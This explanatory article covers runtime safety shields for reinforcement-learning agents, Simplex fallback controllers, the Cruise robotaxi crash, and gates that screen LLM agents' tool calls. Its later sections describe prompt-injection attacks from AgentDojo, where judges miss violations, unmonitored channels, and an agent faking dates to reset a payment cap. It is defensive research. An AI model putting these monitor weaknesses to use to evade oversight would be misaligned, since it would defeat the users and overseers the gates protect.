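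Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalising the agent for unsafe proposals gave the best results for both replacement and projection. But on the larger grid in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiment, the agent with penalties missed the best path. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so an engineer would probably have to try training with and without penalties. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments and could fail altogether.

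### When some risk is unavoidable

The tank's inflow has a firm upper limit, so a shield can rule out overflow completely. But a robot on an icy floor might slip at any step, and a classical shield like the tank's would block every action with even a tiny chance of leading to disaster, which could be most of them. Recent work such as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore aims to limit the probability of reaching a bad state.

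A popular approach compares each action with the safest one available. The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk. The Snake shield can use this rule, looking a limited number of steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues could compute it during play in under a second for up to 17 steps, whereas an earlier shield for a similar game needed about six hours of computation in advance to look 10 steps ahead.

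Small risks can add up even when each decision looks acceptable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third step carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. Taking the risky action at the first step and the safe one at the second gives a total risk of 19%, compared with a minimum of 10%. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action. At the second step, the risks to compare are again 19% and 10%, so the shield allows the risky action again. If the agent takes it both times, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so the shield fails if the operator wanted to keep the risk below 20%.

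One remedy, which Heck and colleagues call an optimistic shield, is to treat the limit as a budget and deduct each risk as the agent takes it. With a limit of 20% and an unavoidable risk of 10%, the budget is 10 percentage points. The first risky action uses 9, leaving 1. The second would use another 8.1 (the extra 9 points multiplied by the 90% chance of getting that far), so the shield blocks it.

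A classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. However, Heck and colleagues prove that for limits strictly between 0 and 100%, some environments have no shield with both properties.

The proof uses an example in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and on each side the agent can choose a safe action or certain disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%, so an acceptable policy can choose disaster on either side but not on both. If the agent chooses disaster on the left, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing such actions on both sides permits a policy that always ends in disaster.

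The optimistic shield allows the risky action on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the side the agent doesn't take and blocks the action on both, which is safe but strict. Heck and colleagues compromise with a shield that permits the risky action on one side only. They build such shields gradually, starting with only the safest actions and adding behaviour the agent has tried, provided the total risk stays within the limit. In their experiments these shields were much more permissive than the other safe ones, although they can need a lot of recorded behaviour. Updating the shield between runs preserves the safety guarantee, but updating it during a run can let an unsafe policy through.

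*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that makes the basic method easier to apply. The program uses a model and a safety rule to compute the risk of every action in every state, then gives the agent a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. In one demonstration, an agent crosses a slippery floor near lava with a risk limit of 1% or 0.1%, and the limit determines how far from the lava the shield keeps it.

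### Changing the rules while the agent runs

The tank's shield doesn't change after it is computed, so if the valve sticks or the operator adds a rule, someone has to compute a new one. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that can adapt during operation to new rules or to actions that stop working.

These shields can also enforce rules that something must eventually happen, which are not safety properties, by making actions that lead towards the goal more likely. For example, a factory robot may have to keep returning to a charging station. An operator can adjust how strongly the shield pushes it there, with a higher setting when the battery is low and a lower one when work should take priority.

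The method requires a model of which states can follow which, but not the transition probabilities that most probabilistic shields need.

### If the model is wrong

The most serious objection to shields is that their guarantees hold only if the model is right. If a fault lets 3 litres a second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102 after three seconds. The shield would have allowed the valve to open even though its proof contained no mistake.

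The construction of the game makes this worse. Any state in which the tank has departed from its abstraction counts as a win for the controller. This is mathematically reasonable, since no controller can guarantee anything about a tank whose behavior is unrestricted. But once the shield observes something the abstraction excludes, it permits every action from then on. A better design would sound an alarm at that point. Krasowski and colleagues describe a step toward this by Fulton and Platzer, who use a second monitor to check whether the model still matches the system's observed behavior.

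Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is their method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the environment. They add that the model can be coarse. The tank model needs only limits on the flow, and a more cautious limit restricts the controller only slightly more. Allowing for an inflow of 3 litres a second would lower the highest level at which the controller may open the valve from 93 to 90 litres. If the level sensor could also be wrong by 1 litre, that level would be 89 litres.

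Krasowski and colleagues note that an overly cautious shield for a car might leave it parked at the side of the road forever. They also consider Alshiekh and colleagues' method suitable only for small problems with a limited number of distinct states, because the computation grows so quickly. It can help if someone finds a good abstraction, as with the car for which only the nearby walls mattered.

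Several recent projects try to reduce the dependence on an exact model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the probabilities vary within a given range, as if an opponent chose them, and defines shields that leave at least one permitted action whichever probabilities the opponent chooses. This approach still requires the range to be correct.

Other shields replace the model with a critic, which learns from experience to estimate how dangerous an action is. The guarantees in *ProSh* (2025) depend on how accurate the critic is, and the theory covers only environments without randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than a shield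 that checked one step at a time, with no loss of performance. This result is weaker than the proof for the tank, because the critic's estimates can be wrong.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the model but learn it during training. As the agent explores, their software estimates the probability of each outcome and computes a new shield from the estimates. They have to decide how often to update the shield and how much risk to accept to get better data. A strict shield keeps the agent away from states where the estimates are poor, so those estimates don't improve. Loosening the shield lets the agent collect data there, but before anyone knows how dangerous those states are.

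## When the fallback is itself an action: backup controllers and automated driving

Working out every safe choice in advance took less than a second for the water tank, but it quickly becomes impractical for something like a car in traffic. In an older, less demanding design, engineers write one simple controller that they trust and make sure it can always take over in time.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

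In the Simplex design, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, although nobody has proved it safe. A second controller is simple enough to verify but usually performs worse. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the second controller when the first one's commands could lead to a safety violation. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting such systems from intruders, describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

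The trusted controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the decision module also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

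To keep the system safe, the decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while the current state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if it breaks no rule and the trusted controller, starting there, will keep the system in recoverable states from then on. There are usually fewer recoverable states than states in a shield's winning region, because only states that this particular controller can handle are recoverable.

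The guarantee also requires the trusted parts to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the trusted controller and the decision module must execute in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. *S3A* describes one remedy, which is to put both on a separate chip from the complex controller.

Some engineers want a more capable backup than they can verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks while the system runs in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They applied this to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, and proved that the aircraft would not collide even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

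### Why braking at 45 metres is too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The trusted controller brakes in a straight line at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take effect half a second after the switch. With speed v, delay t and deceleration b, the car needs

vt + v²/(2b) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

If the decision module switches at 45 metres, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down. It then needs 40 metres to stop but has only 35, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres a second (25 km/h). The braking controller worked as verified, but the decision module switched to it too late.

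Switching at exactly 50 metres is also risky, because the decision module checks only at intervals. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a common solution is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin that covers the most the state can change in one time step. If the module checks every tenth of a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the module should switch once the car is less than 52 metres away.

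At 45 metres, the car might still be able to steer around the obstacle. A shield that considered every possible action could count this state as safe, but a backup that only brakes can no longer stop the car in time. If the backup could also steer, the complex controller could run for longer, but the backup would be harder to verify.

### Testing the backup before each action

The formula works for one obstacle on a straight road. In a more complicated setting, it may be easier to simulate the backup than to calculate all the recoverable states in advance. This is model predictive shielding, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Before each action, the shield does the following:

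1. It predicts the state that the learned policy's proposed action would produce.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that predicted state for a limited number of steps.
3. If the backup stays safe and reaches a state from which it can remain safe indefinitely, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it runs the backup now.

The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle. The table applies the test to actions lasting 0.1 seconds while the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with the same brakes and delay.

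| Distance now | Proposed action | Distance afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 metres | Hold speed | 51.0 metres | 50.0 metres | Allow |
| 53 metres | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 51.0 metres | 51.4 metres | Brake |
| 51 metres | Hold speed | 49.0 metres | 50.0 metres | Brake |

The shield checks whether the backup would work from the state that the action leads to, rather than from the current state. At 51 metres the car can still stop, so a check of the current state would let it continue, but a tenth of a second later it could no longer stop in time.

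The safety proof works like the one for the water tank, with recoverable states in place of the winning region. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this argument by induction, assuming that the car starts in a recoverable state and that the simulation is accurate.

Later versions relax some requirements. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) covers systems with random disturbances. It samples possible futures, so its guarantee of recovery is probabilistic, as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes. The dynamic version looks for the plan back to safety that earns the most reward, so the agent loses less reward when the shield intervenes. All of these versions still need someone to specify which states are safe to return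 to.

*RECREG* (2026) instead trains the backup policy alongside the task policy. The shield then relies on a current estimate of where the backup is safe, which can be wrong, particularly early in training.

### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

Automated cars also need a state to fall back to. The industry calls it a minimal risk condition, and it is usually a stop somewhere out of traffic. It only has to be a stable stopped condition and, despite the name, doesn't have to carry the lowest possible risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

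On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. The times below come from an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version with California's utilities regulator.

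| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The pull-over manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and, in Koopman's judgement, undoubtedly made her injuries much worse. The software had not recognised that someone was trapped. The car stopped because her body was resisting its movement and one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

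Exponent found that the main error was misjudging where the car had been hit. The software located impacts using tracking data from just before contact, when the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car, although she was in front of it. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for a side collision it selected a stop in the outermost lane.

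The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop. Without the map error, the wrong diagnosis might have been harmless.

The software's failure to classify the pedestrian consistently did not affect this choice. Exponent found that the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a person. It needed her location. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

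The braking example fails because the fallback starts too late. The pull-over failed because the software selected it for a situation the car was not in. Timing was not the problem, and the car was able to drive to the edge of the road. A proof that a manoeuvre is safe from one state does not apply when the car is actually in another.

The safest default also changed from acting to doing nothing within two seconds. At 18 mph with someone in the road, continuing as before was dangerous, so the car had to act. Once it had stopped, it should have stayed there. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

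Koopman argues that the car should have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started to pull over. A stationary robotaxi can block traffic or an ambulance, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier breakdowns may have influenced the design. Even so, a few seconds' delay after a known collision seems worth accepting to rule out a case like this one.

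There is less agreement about the first impact. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds beforehand would have avoided contact, which Koopman takes to mean that the car had enough time. But the woman landed in the lane at that same moment, so the car would have had to react instantly or anticipate her fall. Overall, Exponent concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable. Koopman advises readers to assume that reports commissioned by Cruise show the company in the best possible light.

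Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise stated in January 2024 that it had updated the software to address the underlying issues.

### A transfer stopped halfway

Software that doesn't control a physical machine can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is transferring 200 dollars from a customer's savings account, which holds 1,000, to a current account, which holds 50. It uses one tool call for the debit and another for the credit. The debit goes through, but a gate blocks the credit because the current account has reached a limit on incoming payments. The savings account now holds 800 dollars, the current account still holds 50, and 200 dollars are missing.

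This appears to contradict Ray's result that blocking a call can't break a rule that is still intact. It depends on what the rule is:

- "The two balances always add up to 1,050 dollars" is a safety property, but the debit breaks it. A gate that enforced this rule would reject every transfer made in two calls.
- "Every debit is eventually followed by a matching credit" is not a safety property, just like the earlier rule about refunds and emails, and the blocked call doesn't break it.
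- "Every debit is followed by a matching credit within a minute" is a safety property, and probably the closest to what the bank wants. Here, doing nothing breaks the rule once the minute is up.

Ray's model leaves out the effects of delay, so it doesn't cover the last rule. If the half-finished transfer has a deadline, it resembles the moving car, because the no-op is safe only for a while.

The test from model predictive shielding also works here. Before allowing the debit, the gate should check that it would allow the credit too, and that a backup is available if the credit fails anyway, for instance because another payment uses up the limit in between. The obvious backup is a compensating action that returns the 200 dollars to the savings account.

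The gate must then let its own backup through. If it holds all credits above 100 dollars for approval, it will also hold the repair, and the money will stay missing until someone reviews the repair. If the bank's software supports it, a simpler solution is to give the agent a single transfer tool that changes both balances or neither, so the agent can't stop halfway.

### A guardrail that learns when and how to recover

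Most guardrails for language agents block outputs they classify as unsafe, which leaves the agent in the situation it was already in. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail that combines a monitor, which predicts whether an action will lead to failure, with a fallback policy, which supplies a safer action.

The training starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent with a budget, the margin is the budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. The value of a situation z, meaning what the agent has recently observed and done, is

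V(z) = the maximum over all policies of the minimum of ℓ(s) over all future steps.

V(z) measures how close the agent will come to failure from state z if it does its best to stay away. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable. The states where V(z) is at least 0 correspond to the winning region.

To estimate this value, Pandya and colleagues adapted Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning adds up future rewards, so a large gain later can make up for a loss now. Their version moves each estimate towards

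(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

where s′ and z′ come after the action and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Because of the minimum, good results later can't compensate for a crash. If the estimate for a proposed action is above 0, the action runs. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes its own choice. The same estimates therefore provide both the monitor and the fallback policy.

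ReGuard is a guardrail built from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, and trained in simulators that returned the actual outcome of each action.

One test used a simulated shop with a budget of $50. In one case the cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove only five before checkout. An unguarded agent based on Llama-3.1-8B removed items costing $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, leaving $118.98 worth of items in the cart.

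The third removal was the decisive mistake because it made finishing within budget impossible. The best remaining option was to keep the items costing 34.00 and 16.99 dollars, for a total of 50.99. A check for the largest item at checkout would have come two steps too late. ReGuard removed a different set of five items and finished at 40.94 dollars.

ReGuard stayed within budget on seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The untrained Llama models stayed within budget on four or five. With so few carts, this is weak evidence that the training helped.

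In the more informative driving test, a simulated car had to pass obstacles, and the guardrail received only a written description of the scene. When ReGuard made every decision itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison guardrail with direct access to the car's true position reached the goal in 85.2%. GPT-5 reached it in 39.5%, but its thinking was set to minimal, so this result is weak evidence of how well it or newer models could do with more time to reason.

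Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrails to protect three other language models as they drove. They compared ReGuard with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a guardrail that detects danger but has no recovery policy, so it could only stop. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it intervened, as if the car could halt instantly. It did not raise the share of runs that reached the goal. ReGuard achieved the highest share with all three models.

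Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard made little difference, even though one of the policies tried reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone, more often than ReGuard did. LlamaGuard's monitor had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often handed over control too late for any policy to prevent one. This is the 45-metre problem again, and it is good evidence for training the monitor and the fallback together.

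ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions that led to a state from which the fallback failed to recover. Simplex is designed to exclude misses of this kind. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 1%. For a car, most engineers would presumably accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

In a last experiment, another language model played a driver, and the fallback was a sentence of advice to that driver. When the guardrail intervened only in danger, it raised safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver, not to choose the manoeuvre.

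Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, and that each guardrail enforces one fixed rule. A shopping cart is easy to simulate because its total is simple arithmetic. For an agent that sends emails, the developer would have to simulate how the recipients react.

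## What a gate can guarantee for an email and payments assistant

A gate can enforce many rules on emails and payments without predicting how anyone will react to them. It only has to compare each proposed call with the calls that have already run. In a preprint from July 2026, Ray works out which rules a gate can enforce this way. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user under three rules:

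- The data rule: the assistant never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- The cap: transfers to any one payee never exceed a set amount per day.
- The revocation rule: once the user has revoked access, the assistant sends nothing more.

Software can check the cap and the revocation rule exactly, using a running total and a yes-or-no flag. The data rule is harder to check because any program that decides whether an email contains personal data will sometimes be wrong.

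### Allow, block or substitute

The table follows a gate with a cap of 500 dollars per payee per day.

| Event | What the gate has stored | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer 300 dollars to Dana | Dana: 0 today | Allow |
| Transfer 250 dollars to Dana | Dana: 300 today | Block, as the total would be 550 |
| Transfer 200 dollars to Dana | Dana: 300 today | Allow |
| Transfer 400 dollars to Omar | Omar: 0 today | Allow |
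| The user revokes access | Access: active | Set the flag |
| Email Omar | Access: revoked | Block |

The blocked 250 dollars do not count towards Dana's total, because the history contains only calls that took effect. The gate could also have substituted a transfer of 200 dollars, the amount remaining under the cap. Whether part of a payment is better than none depends on what the money is for.

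The gate keeps a separate total for each payee and date, so it never has to reset a total. The date must come from a clock that the agent can't influence, or the agent could get a new allowance by supplying tomorrow's date.

In Ray's version, revoking access stops only actions that send something. The user presumably wants transfers to stop too, but a gate enforces the rule as written, so the developer has to write the rule to cover transfers.

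Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, set two requirements for software that monitors another program. Ray adapts both to gates:

- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the calls that run obey the rule.
- Transparency: if the agent's proposals already obey the rule, the gate runs each of them unchanged and at the step where the agent proposed it.

To enforce a rule in Ray's sense, a gate has to be both sound and transparent. A gate could be sound by blocking everything, which would make it useless, or transparent by allowing everything, which would offer no protection.

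### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray's main theorem assumes that the gate always has correct answers to the questions its rule depends on, such as whether an email contains personal data. Let P be the set of infinite sequences of calls that obey the rule. Let Good(P) be the set of finite histories that some continuation could still turn into a sequence in P. If P contains at least one sequence, then

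a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ R,

where R contains every set of histories that the gate's machinery can recognise. Ray's machinery has a finite number of internal states, registers that store data such as a name, and counters such as the total for each payee. For a gate that can run any program, the second condition is simply that some program can always decide whether a history belongs to Good(P).

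One half of the proof builds a gate that tracks the history and blocks any call that would take the history out of Good(P). The gate is sound because every violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, and the gate blocks that step. It is transparent because a compliant sequence never leaves Good(P), so the gate never blocks any of its calls.

The other half shows that no gate can enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Suppose the rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", and the agent makes a payment and then checks the account balance forever without sending a confirmation. The run could still become compliant after each check, so a transparent gate must allow the payment and every check. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule, so it is not sound. The same argument works for any rule that can be broken without a definite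 step at which the violation happens.

Ray's definition of soundness needs a small correction for this half to work. The definition excludes only runs with a beginning that no continuation can repair. The endless balance checks have no such beginning, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound. The proof works if soundness instead requires the whole infinite run to obey the rule. The conclusion isn't really in doubt, since Ligatti and colleagues had already proved a very similar result for monitors of ordinary programs.

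Neither partly random decisions nor substitution lets a gate enforce more rules. But substitution can make the gate less disruptive if it has a safe replacement that is more useful than a no-op. For example, an email with the card number removed may still serve most of its purpose.

Developers can already write rules for tool calls in dedicated languages, such as those of Progent and AgentSpec, two systems that *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes. They might also want software to check the rules, for example to find out whether a rule can ever block anything, since a cap with a mistyped condition might never trigger. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, so answering the question is as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops.

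The question can be answered for a more limited language, in which counters only go up and rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers. The cap and the revocation rule both fit Ray's limits. For the cap, the software needs to examine only one payee, because the payees' totals do not affect each other.

### Holding a payment until its confirmation

An edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, including actions it suppressed earlier. It can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until a confirmation arrives, then releasing the payment and the confirmation together.

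Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes apples, the monitor holds back that action until it receives the payment, then releases both actions together. If the customer does something else first, the monitor issues a warning and aborts the sale.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that if every run eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any property of a single run that a program can check. It holds back the program's actions until the run so far obeys the property, releases them, and starts holding again. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later extended the theory to programs that may never stop. They showed that, under some technical conditions, the enforceable rules include every safety property and some non-safety properties.

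An edit automaton gets its extra power from delaying actions. If it has to release each valid action before considering the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, it can enforce only safety properties. A gate can't enforce the confirmation rule because it must allow, block or substitute each action at once and can't hold it. Ray attributes this weakness to payments being irreversible, but that isn't quite the reason, since even an irreversible payment can wait before it commits.

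Holding calls can deadlock an agent. The agent may wait for a result showing that the payment succeeded before it sends a confirmation. If the monitor holds the payment until it receives that confirmation, neither will be sent. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that requiring monitors to release actions without delay is usually right for interactive programs, where an action must return a value before the program can continue.

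*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) adds this requirement to the theory by making every action return a result. Monitors in that model can still enforce all safety properties and some other rules.

The assistant's developer has several ways around the deadlock. The agent might propose the payment and the confirmation in the same turn, or the monitor might return "payment queued" as the result, which is a form of delayed commit. The developer could also replace the rule with the safety property "no new payment while an earlier one lacks a confirmation". An ordinary gate can enforce this by blocking the second payment. This doesn't guarantee that every payment gets a confirmation, but it limits unconfirmed payments to one at a time.

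### What the guarantee leaves out

A no-op can't take the history out of Good(P), but Ray's model leaves out the indirect effects of blocking. If the gate blocks a rent payment to enforce the cap, the rent may be late.

The guarantee also covers only calls that pass through the gate. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to enforce a rule if it can't observe all the relevant actions. If the assistant also pays Dana through a web browser that the gate doesn't check, the gate's total will be too low. The total will be too high if the gate adds 300 dollars for a transfer that the bank then rejects. The gate will then block later payments that the cap permits, unless the developer corrects the total using the bank's response.

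A monitor that checks one run at a time can't enforce some privacy rules. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier "please call us" only when a customer's account is overdrawn. The email contains no personal data, but a supplier who knows the pattern learns that the account is overdrawn. Detecting this leak requires comparing the email with what the assistant would have sent if the account were in credit. Ligatti and colleagues classify such information-flow rules as policies on sets of runs, which a monitor generally can't enforce because it observes only the current run.

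### When the judge can be wrong

The gate needs a judge to enforce the data rule. A judge is a program that estimates whether a call breaks a rule. In most of Ray's experiments, the judge is a language model that rates each proposed action from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses (violating actions that the gate lets through) but increases false blocks (compliant actions that it stops).

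A judge's performance depends heavily on the kind of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, as a judge of agents' actions. In a set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, it missed 15% of the violations and had a false-block rate of 9%. On instructions from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents, it missed 46% and had a false-block rate of 10%.

The developer can rely less on the judge. The gate can check exactly whether a recipient is on the approved list, so it needs the judge only for emails to other people. If those are rare, the developer could block them all and do without a judge. If the list is correct, this would enforce the data rule exactly, but the assistant could no longer send harmless emails to new contacts.

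Even a fairly low miss rate becomes a problem over many steps. Suppose the agent proposes H violating emails and the judge misses each one with probability b, independently of the others. The probability that it catches a given email is 1 − b, so the probability that it catches all of them is (1 − b)^H. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − b)^H.

With b = 0.05 and H = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reducing it to 5% would require a judge with a miss rate of about 0.5%. The risk is also lower if most proposals are harmless. If each of the ten has only a 10% chance of being a violation, the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)¹⁰, or about 5%.

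The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the agent proposes the same email ten times and the judge always gives it the same score, either all ten get through or none do, and the risk stays at 5%. At the other extreme, if no two misses ever occur in the same run, the risk is 10 × 5%, or 50%. The miss rate alone therefore only narrows the risk to between 5% and 50%.

Ray also describes a way to choose a threshold without assuming independence. The developer collects n examples of violations and has the judge score them. To keep the average risk over H steps to at most δ, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)δ/H rounded down. If k is 0, the gate blocks everything. This method works only if the violations the agent later proposes are statistically similar to the examples.

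This needs many examples of violations. For a 5% risk limit over ten steps, k reaches 1 only with at least 199 violations. Ray had 35 violating instructions from AgentDojo and used half of them at a time to set the threshold. With a 5% limit on a single step, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a 10% limit, a gate using the language model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

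A threshold calibrated on ordinary data need not hold when someone is deliberately trying to get violations past the judge.

### What the agent does after a block

Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so a developer who counts the calls a gate would have blocked in logs from an agent without one can get a badly wrong estimate of the gate's effect. Some gates rely on this change in behavior. *LEANGUARD* describes ToolSafe, a guardrail that checks individual tool calls and returns feedback for the agent to use in its later reasoning.

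Ray proves that logs from ungated runs can't show, in general, whether a gate is safe for a given agent. Two agents may behave identically when nothing blocks them, but if a gate blocks the first call, one may stop while the other proposes a new violation. Their ungated logs have the same statistics, so no analysis of those logs can reveal which agent the developer has, and a gate that is safe for the first agent may not be safe for the second.

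A small model with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. The judge gives the agent's first proposal a high or a low score. If the gate allows the proposal, the run ends. Otherwise, the agent makes one more proposal, which always gets a low score.

| First score | Share of runs | Chance that the first proposal is a violation | Chance that the next one is a violation after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
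| High | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

Without a gate, a violation occurs in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of runs. A gate that blocks only high-scoring proposals lowers this to 36%. Low-scoring violations still occur in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of runs, and in another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, the agent is blocked, tries again, and proposes a violation with a low score. An estimate based on the ungated logs would be only 12%, because it would omit these retries.

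To keep the risk to 5%, a gate that stores the first score has to block an average of about 0.55 compliant proposals per run, while a gate that compares each score with one fixed threshold has to block about 1.14. Storing the first score helps because the gate can then block the second proposal when the first one scored high.

### 949 runs with and without a gate

Ray also tested gates on a real agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The agent performed AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work while an attacker tried to make it pursue a different goal. Ray ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates.

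| Gate | Calls blocked | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it blocked more than three quarters of all calls, and the agent completed fewer tasks. The lighter gate had little effect on task success, but its reduction in successful attacks from 45 to 30 could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

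Gates often reduced task success in one setting and prevented attacks in another. None of the attacks on the 560 office tasks succeeded, even without a gate, but the stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In banking, the stricter gate prevented all 12 attacks that had succeeded without a gate, and task success barely changed, at 37.5% compared with 38.2%. It blocked 91% of calls there, so the share of blocked calls seems to be a poor guide to how much useful work a gate prevents. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked call would also raise that share.

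The stricter gate used a judge with 3 billion parameters and the lighter one a judge with 7 billion, but the gates also had different thresholds, so the results don't show which judge is better. A separate test suggests why the smaller judge might block so widely. Ray gave each judge 123 tool calls in two contexts, one where the user had requested the call and one where the request appeared only in untrusted text from a tool. The smaller judge gave both versions the same score in 108 cases, while a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116. If a judge's scores don't depend on who requested a payment, a gate that uses them can stop unauthorised payments only by stopping many legitimate ones too.

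To test whether blocking can also cause attacks to succeed, Ray reran the 389 episodes outside office work and compared them one by one. Of the attacks, 34 succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking had changed the agent's later behaviour.

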